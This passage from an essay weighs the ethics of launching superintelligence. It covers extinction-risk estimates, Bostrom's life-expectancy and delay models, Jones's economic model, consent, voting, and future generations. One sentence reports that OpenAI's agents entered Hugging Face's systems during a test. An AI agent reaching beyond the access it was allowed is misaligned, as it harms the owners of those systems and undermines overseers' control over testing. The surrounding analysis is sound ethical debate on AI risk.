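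Investors could decide whether to buy the shares after reading the warning, and many bought them. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. But people who declined to buy face the same danger from the technology as those who bought. Even the buyers have little control over it. According to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the company's seven founders hold the power, and public shareholders get no say in how they use it.

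### Estimates that nobody can check

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, his estimate covered severe misuse of AI and the destabilising of society as well as extinction. Nolan nevertheless reports Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity as 10 to 25 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

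Surveys of larger groups give lower but similarly unreliable figures. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from people being unable to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

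The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that someone can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.01 per cent risk of something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose using these estimates to justify restrictions on AI development, and prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

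Estimates of the extinction risk are unreliable, but governments have to decide anyway, and letting development continue is also a decision. If nobody can establish that the risk is 10 per cent, nobody can establish that it is one in a million either. They may only need to know whether their decision would change within the range of estimates that informed people defend. Someone who would refuse a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1 or 20 per cent.

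The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. Operators of nuclear power stations already have to do something like this, and it seems a fair demand of anyone who endangers other people. But a patient may reasonably accept a large risk if the alternative is worse, and some people think humanity is in that position.

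### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger, now thinks surgery is a better comparison. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines a patient with severe heart disease who expects to live only a few more months. An operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she will have many healthy years. Bostrom thinks everyone is in a similar position, because ageing and disease will kill nearly all of us within a few decades and a superintelligence might prevent that.

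His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If a superintelligence kept everybody's health at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, each person's chance of dying would stay at about 0.07 per cent a year, and they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching the superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

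(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Bostrom has since stressed that this calculation shows only that launching would increase life expectancy under these assumptions, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He goes on to build models that include some of the factors it leaves out.

The result depends heavily on how much value we give to the later centuries. Bostrom also considers people who care 3 per cent less about each successive year. Applying that discount to the simple calculation lowers the threshold from 97 to about 44 per cent, because the distant centuries then count for almost nothing. Many people do care less about later years, though some philosophers think it is irrational to discount a year of life merely because it comes later.

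People may also value extra years less when they already have many ahead of them. Bostrom observes that few would toss a coin that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. His adjustment for this is mild. Without discounting, it still implies that someone should accept any risk of death below 40 per cent to double their remaining years. Most people would surely refuse even at a much lower risk.

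Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. The simple calculation would then favour killing 96 per cent of people, chosen by lot, to give the rest 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would accept this. Frick's decomposition test can partly explain why the lottery seems worse than the launch. The lottery requires somebody to kill particular people who by then have nothing to gain, while a launch that either saves or kills everyone singles nobody out. But the launch is worse in another respect, because the lottery would leave 320 million people to carry on and a failed launch would leave nobody.

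### The old, the young and the average

The average of 40 years conceals large differences between people. If someone has L years left and would gain G more from a successful launch, their life expectancy rises if

(1 − x) × (L + G) > L

so the highest risk that is worth taking for them is

G / (L + G)

If success extends everyone's life to 1,400 more years, how long a person would otherwise live makes little difference, because even someone with 70 years left gains life expectancy at any risk of death below 95 per cent. It matters much more if the benefits are modest.

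| Years left now | Threshold if everyone gains 20 years | Threshold if everyone gets 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 99% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 70 | 22% | 95% |

Suppose launching a superintelligence would give everyone 20 more years of life if they survive, but has a 30 per cent risk of killing everyone. Someone with 10 years left could expect 21, while someone with 70 years left could expect 63. If the population is split equally between the two, launching raises average life expectancy by two years but lowers it by seven for those with 70 years left.

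Ex ante contractualism doesn't necessarily protect the people who lose. Suppose nine-tenths of the population have 70 years left and the rest have 10. Launching superintelligence now would give each older person 11 more expected years and take seven from each younger person, lowering average life expectancy by about five years. If contractualists compare complaints one by one, an older person's complaint against not launching is stronger than a younger person's complaint against launching, so a tenth of the population would be permitted to risk everyone's lives. The young could reply that taking away years people would otherwise have had is worse than failing to provide extra ones. They could also ask for another option, such as waiting until the technology is safer or using less dangerous AI to develop the medicines.

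Bostrom acknowledges the conflict. He thinks people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives priority to the worse off, it has a further reason to hurry.

An opponent might say that a person of 80, unlike a child of 10, has already had a full life. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because they often bring illness and loneliness. If people had their health back and their friends were still alive, they might enjoy their hundredth year as much as their twentieth. His reply is convincing about the value of the extra years, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about fairness, because the child would be risking seventy years that the older person has already had.

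### How long to wait

Developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting has a cost, because people who die in the meantime get no benefit. In Bostrom's basic model of delay, let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. To maximise life expectancy, developers should wait until the risk of universal death has fallen to

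(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately | 50% |
| 5% | After 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | After 7.3 years | 10% |
| 90% | After 1.7 years | 1% |

The wait is short if safety research goes very well, because the danger soon disappears. Waiting is also pointless if research goes very badly, because people keep dying while the launch hardly gets any safer. Long waits make sense only when progress falls between these extremes. But the first row also implies that if safety research is going slowly, humanity should launch immediately despite an even chance of extinction.

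The model overstates the harm of short delays. Its death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year from the start. By Bostrom's own count, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of humanity. Most people alive today will die much later, when they are old. If we use 0.8 per cent in the formula and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 12 per cent, rather than 32. This correction is rough, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

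In a more detailed model, Bostrom distinguishes the years before a system is ready from a pause between finishing it and releasing it. He expects researchers to make the fastest progress at the start of the pause, because they can study the real system and use it in their work. So he often favours building it quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years. He also recommends basing the release on safety tests instead of a date fixed in advance.

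Pausing before release is sensible if the developer can wait. But the Straits Times reports that Anthropic's revenue depends on new models and that the company regards continuous releases as part of staying at the forefront. A company with a finished superintelligence would be under much greater pressure to release it. Testing during the pause could also be dangerous, as OpenAI's agents showed when they entered Hugging Face's systems during a test. Bostrom worries that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

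The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his main example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of a person's current spending. It is worth running the AI for longer as long as

1% × v < 10%

which means until v reaches 10. Jones starts v at 6. It rises as people get richer, because another holiday matters less to them while staying alive matters more. With one standard assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33 per cent risk of extinction for incomes 55 times higher. If extra money loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion parameter of 2 instead of 1, society should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 per cent.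 Both assumptions are common in economics, so the model can't tell us which risk to accept. As Bostrom notes, people should tolerate much more risk in this model if AI also lowers death rates, because they are then exchanging some chance of life for a longer life and not only for money.

### A patient who is awake

In Bostrom's comparison, the patient decides for herself after her surgeon explains the odds, and she may refuse the operation even if it would greatly increase her life expectancy. Surgeons sometimes operate on an unconscious patient without asking, because she would probably agree and will die if they wait. Hypothetical consent is a good justification here, but only because nobody can ask her. If she is awake, her good reasons to agree don't entitle a surgeon to operate without her agreement.

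People can be asked whether they consent, though asking everyone would be difficult. Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would decline, but at least the driver asked. Häggström remarks that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

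Driverless taxis also put pedestrians at risk without asking each of them, and an expected benefit may be enough to justify that. One difference with superintelligence is the size of the risk. People have little reason to complain that they weren't consulted about a danger smaller than that of walking to the shops, but almost anyone would want to be consulted about a one-in-ten chance of death. Reasonable people also disagree far more about large gambles. Someone with 40 years left to live could reasonably risk them for a chance of 1,400, and her neighbour could reasonably refuse. A developer therefore can't justify the gamble by claiming that everyone would have reason to agree to it.

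In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He also objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and that Bostrom's models account for how long and how well people live but largely leave out what they want. He thinks most people would consider you mad if you asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they'd accept in return for living to 1,000.

Bostrom warns that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström sees this as avoiding responsibility, because Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later work. That seems a little harsh, since a calculation of life expectancy can be useful even if it leaves out other ethical considerations. But Bostrom also writes in his summary that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". A policymaker could easily read that as permission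 to take the risk, even though it doesn't come from the people who might die.

### Whether a vote could bind those who refuse

Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

A statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, makes a similar demand. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it is safe. It makes sense to ask for both, because scientists can judge whether the danger is small but have no special authority to accept it for other people, and public support doesn't make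 a system safe. The statement doesn't specify how much support would count as strong.

There is currently little sign of such support. In the institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast, unregulated development. The institute is a campaign group, so the poll's wording may favour its cause, and a poll of one country can't show what the rest of the world thinks. But the result fits the Australian survey, in which half the respondents refused a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe even for twenty extra years of life.

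For comparison, if only life expectancy mattered, a gain of 20 years would justify a risk of up to 22 per cent for someone with 70 years left. Bostrom suggests several reasons why people's answers may differ from such calculations. They may misunderstand their own interests, but they may also care about their grandchildren or about generations not yet born, which isn't a mistake that an expert could correct on their behalf.

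Suppose a worldwide vote did approve the launch. The case for respecting the result is that nobody can opt out of either decision. If humanity launches, people who voted no still face the danger, and if it doesn't, dying people who voted yes lose their chance of a cure. When everyone has to live with the same outcome, a vote at least treats them as equals, which is better than leaving the decision to seven founders.

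However, a vote can be unfair even if everybody follows the rules. In the example with a gain of 20 years and a 30 per cent risk, launching raises life expectancy for anyone with fewer than about 47 years left, which worldwide means roughly people over thirty. They make up only about half of humanity but around seven in ten adults, because about three in ten people are under 18. If all adults voted to maximise their own life expectancy, the launch would win easily, even though it would lower the life expectancy of nearly all children, who could not vote.

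Voters would also need to know how many such risks they were approving. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction for the benefits of advanced AI. If companies took a separate 2 per cent risk with every major release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. So a vote should limit the total risk.

A fair vote could give a launch democratic authority, but it wouldn't mean that those who voted no had consented. Democracies don't usually let a majority expose a minority to a high chance of death merely because the majority expects to benefit. The majority would share the danger, which counts in favour of a launch, but not enough to justify a 30 per cent chance of killing people who refused. A vote would do much more to justify a launch if the remaining risk were very small, scientists broadly agreed on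 that, and waiting longer would achieve little.

### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can't object to extinction on this ground, because people who never exist can't reject a principle. She thinks extinction can still be wrong because people who do exist might die early or painfully, or suffer from knowing that nobody will come after them.

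On this view, the loss of future generations matters only to the extent that people like Häggström care about it, and many will think that gives it too little weight. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about how much worse extinction is than other disasters will accept very long delays for a small increase in safety. Bostrom argued in 2003 that such delays could be right if we count everyone who might ever live. His 2026 paper omits this perspective, which largely explains its case for haste.

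Even contractualists should count more people than Bostrom does. If the launch takes place in 2040, a child born in 2030 will be ten and will have as much to lose as anyone else. She doesn't exist today, but she will by the time the launch endangers her. Counting her also strengthens the case for waiting, because a delay doesn't harm her before she is born and may make the launch safer. Contractualists should also count people born after a launch that leaves humanity alive but badly governed by machines. They will exist and could complain about the world they were born into, although philosophers disagree about whether that complaint succeeds if they would not have existed otherwise.

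### The deaths that waiting allows

People who want to move quickly can argue that refusing the risk also imposes deaths. On this view, if a superintelligence could have saved the 62 million people who die each year, a campaigner who delays it by a year is also responsible for those deaths.

The deaths that a superintelligence might have prevented matter, but not all of them are quite "imposed", because a company that decides not to build one leaves everyone's chance of dying where it was. A government that forbids others to build one does something more serious, because it takes away a chance of rescue that people might otherwise have had. Like an official who stops a dying man from taking an experimental drug, it owes those people a good reason.

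One good reason is that the launch would endanger other people. Each percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million expected deaths. So someone who counts deaths from waiting and deaths from the launch equally should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who thinks killing people is worse than failing to save them should accept the delay for a smaller reduction in risk. The man who wants the experimental drug has a strong claim to risk his own life, but no hospital would give it to him if it might also kill everyone else in the building.
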